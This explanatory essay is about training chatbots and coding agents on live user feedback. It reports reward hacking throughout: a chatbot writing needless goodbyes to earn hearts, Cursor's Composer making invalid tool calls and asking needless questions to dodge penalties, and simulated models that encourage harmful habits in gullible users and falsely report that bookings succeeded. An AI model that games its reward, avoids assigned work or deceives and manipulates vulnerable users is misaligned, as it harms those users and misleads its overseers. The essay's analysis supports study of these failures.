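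Han and colleagues tested whether labels on single replies could replace comparisons. They took Anthropic's public comparisons of helpful replies, kept one reply from each pair, and labeled it 1 if the crowdworker had chosen it and 0 otherwise. A reward model trained on these single replies was only about 3% less accurate at picking the better reply in a pair than one trained on the comparisons. This result overstates how well the method should work on hearts, because each label recorded whether a crowdworker preferred that reply to another reply to the same message, and a heart doesn't record a comparison.

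A second test is more convincing. The researchers had ten versions of the chatbot answer the same 10,000 prompts, so differences in their average P[Love] scores must have come from the replies. The correlation between a version's average score and its effect on the rate of hearts in a live test was 0.95.

The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight on P[Love]. All three used a reward model for helpfulness, weighted 0.7, and one for safety, weighted 0.3, both trained on hired annotators' judgments. In the live test, the researchers randomly assigned users to a version and recorded reactions to at least a million prompts per version.

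| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on P[Love] | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average P[Love] score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Change in hearts, live test | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

The aggressive version received about 1,280 hearts per million messages, compared with 1,000 for the baseline. Chance can't plausibly explain this difference. The 9.7% gain is less certain, because its p-value was 0.034 and the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one person may have sent many. Grouping prompts by user would probably widen the margin of error.

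Most of the visible change was in tone. Replies became more cheerful and contained more exclamation marks, but their average length hardly changed. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where users had already left the most hearts.

The more cheerful versions scored lower on helpfulness. The researchers report losses of 4% and 16%, but these percentages mean little because only differences between reward scores matter. If the scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the aggressive version's loss of 0.25 means annotators would prefer the baseline's reply about 56% of the time. This loss is modest, but it doesn't quite fit the paper's claim that the 28% gain came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety".

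P[Love] also had trouble distinguishing factual replies from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals because users seldom react warmly to them. The researchers' metrics for the three versions don't include sycophancy, so the experiment doesn't show whether the chatbot began to agree with users' mistakes.

### Why the chatbot said goodbye

When users typed gibberish or just "ok", the aggressive version sometimes answered with a farewell and repeated it at the next turn. The researchers found no such repetition in the moderate version and reported no visible reward hacking. But the moderate version's share of messages containing "bye" had nearly tripled, and one of its published replies to a greeting tells the user that it was nice chatting. Both versions also ended about half as many replies with a follow-up question as the baseline.

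Han and colleagues traced the farewells to the training data. Users often left a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to receive one as the average message. The users were probably thanking the chatbot for the whole conversation, but the reward model credited the last message. The policy could then raise its score by writing farewells, which was easier to learn than holding a conversation that users liked enough to leave a heart.

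The goodbyes can explain only a little of the 28% rise in hearts. The aggressive version wrote about 2.1 more goodbyes per 100 messages than the baseline. Even if each was twice as likely as an average message to get a heart, as natural farewells in the training data were, the extra goodbyes would have raised the total by only about 2%. The rest of the rise most likely came from the warmer tone, which users seem to have liked and the researchers counted as an improvement.

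The habit may have grown because each reward model scored replies only to its own set of prompts, so a pointless goodbye on a P[Love] prompt wasn't penalized for being unhelpful. The researchers suggest giving credit for P[Love] only when the helpfulness score is high, though they didn't test this. Training P[Love] on newer reactions might also have helped, since it was trained on reactions collected before the policy developed this habit. A user who types "ok" and gets a third farewell is unlikely to leave a heart.

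### New versions every few hours at Cursor

Cursor collects reactions to its newest version, so its labels are always fresh. It began with Tab, a feature that suggests a programmer's next edit. In a simplified example of its reward, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give an accepted suggestion 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and 0 when Tab shows nothing. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, the average reward for showing it is

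0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

In a simplified version of the reward for Cursor's Tab model, showing a suggestion has a positive expected reward only if the user has more than a 25% chance of accepting it. The real reward is more complicated and also depends on the size of the suggestion. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the reactions for the next update. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and Tab had mainly stopped making suggestions that users would have rejected.

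Cursor later used a similar method for Composer, a model that edits code and runs commands at a user's request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a Cursor post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues published on March 26, 2026, describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, converts the users' responses into rewards and updates the model. It then tests the new version and releases it if performance hasn't dropped significantly.

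Cursor doesn't list all the responses that count toward the reward in its post, but says that part of the reward depends on the edits the model makes. It judged the results by whether those edits stayed in the user's code and whether the user sent a dissatisfied follow-up. In a live test of Composer 1.5, edits stayed 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-ups were 3.13% less common. Cursor published no sample sizes or margins of error for these figures.

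Composer also learned two ways to avoid a bad score. One was to make invalid requests to the tools it uses to read files or run commands. Cursor had been discarding these cases, so they never received a negative reward, while a valid attempt at a task Composer was likely to fail usually did. Training therefore made invalid requests more common on such tasks. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures.

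Composer also began asking clarifying questions when an edit was risky. It wasn't penalized for code it didn't write, so asking a question was safer than making an edit the user might dislike. Cursor wanted it to ask when a request was ambiguous, but the reward never favored editing over asking, even when the request was clear. The share of replies with edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

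A reward of zero for doing nothing had worked well for Tab, because a programmer who is typing hasn't asked for a suggestion and loses little if none appears. Composer users have asked for work, so the same zero reward let the model avoid a penalty by not doing the work.

Cursor doesn't report that users liked either behavior. The engineers' rules for turning responses into reward had gaps, and more careful users would not have fixed them. New reactions from users couldn't have corrected the broken requests either, because Cursor discarded those cases before training.

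Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real users are trying to finish their work. They write that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it leads to a better model by definition. That condition is hard to meet. Programmers can run the code they receive, which gives them better evidence than someone who asks for an opinion. But the students in Wen and colleagues' study could also run the programs they judged, and they still accepted many wrong ones. Cursor noticed the needless questions because they reduced the number of edits. An edit with a hidden bug wouldn't reduce that number, and could count as a success for as long as the user kept it.

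### Users who are easily swayed

None of OpenAI, Meta or Cursor has reported that its model learned to treat gullible users differently. Williams and colleagues simulated what might happen if some users rewarded harmful replies. They started with Llama 3 8B, which Meta had trained to behave safely, and had another language model play the user and rate replies from 1 to 10. They counted the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. After each round of training, they collected new conversations with the updated model.

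The researchers used four kinds of conversation, in which a user confided a harmful habit to a therapy chatbot, asked an assistant to make a booking when the booking tool was broken, sought advice about trying something risky, or raised a political question. When every simulated user rewarded harmful replies, the model learned to give them within a few rounds. It encouraged theft and drug use, and told users that failed bookings had gone through. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters developed similar problems.

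Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users easy to influence. The model received a short profile of each user, which described some as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and others as independent. Even when just 2% of users rewarded the model for encouraging their harmful habits, it learned to encourage those users while treating nearly everyone else appropriately.

A simple calculation explains how so few users can have this effect. Suppose that a share s of the users with a certain trait are easily swayed. A harmful reply gains G in reward with them and loses L with everyone else. It raises the average reward if

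sG > (1 − s)L

If 2% of users are easily swayed and the policy can't tell them from the rest, the behavior raises the average reward only if the gain with those users is more than 49 times the loss with the others. But if only easily swayed users have a trait that the policy can detect, any gain with that group is enough. The trait doesn't have to be related to gullibility. In one run, the two groups differed only in their favorite color, and the policy learned to use that to tell them apart.

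The policy could also identify easily swayed users by talking to them, though it often made mistakes. When the researchers gave both groups identical opening information, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with easily swayed users and 20% of those with the others.

The safeguards worked only partly. Adding standard safety examples did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying that a booking had succeeded and instead tried to talk the user out of making one.

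Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change. When 2% of users were easily swayed, the therapy model scored the same as before training. The sycophancy tests OpenAI plans to run before each release can catch a model that flatters everyone, but they may miss one that behaves badly only with a few people.

The simulation can't show how often real users would teach a model to do this. Williams and colleagues wrote the prompts for how simulated users rated replies, so they assumed the harmful preference instead of discovering it. The simulation was also unrealistic in that the booking tool always failed and taking bad advice made users happier. Real users react rarely and for many reasons, and companies combine their reactions with other rewards, so the signal from a small group might be too weak to matter.

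The researchers reply that their result needs only a small minority of real users to react as the simulated ones did. That is a reasonable defense of the claim that targeting can happen, but not of any estimate of how often it does. The researchers decided against an experiment with real people because of cost and ethical problems. An outside test is likely to miss the behavior if it doesn't include the kinds of users and conversations that the model trained on. The developer has those conversations and could check whether the model gives different advice to people who describe the same problem.
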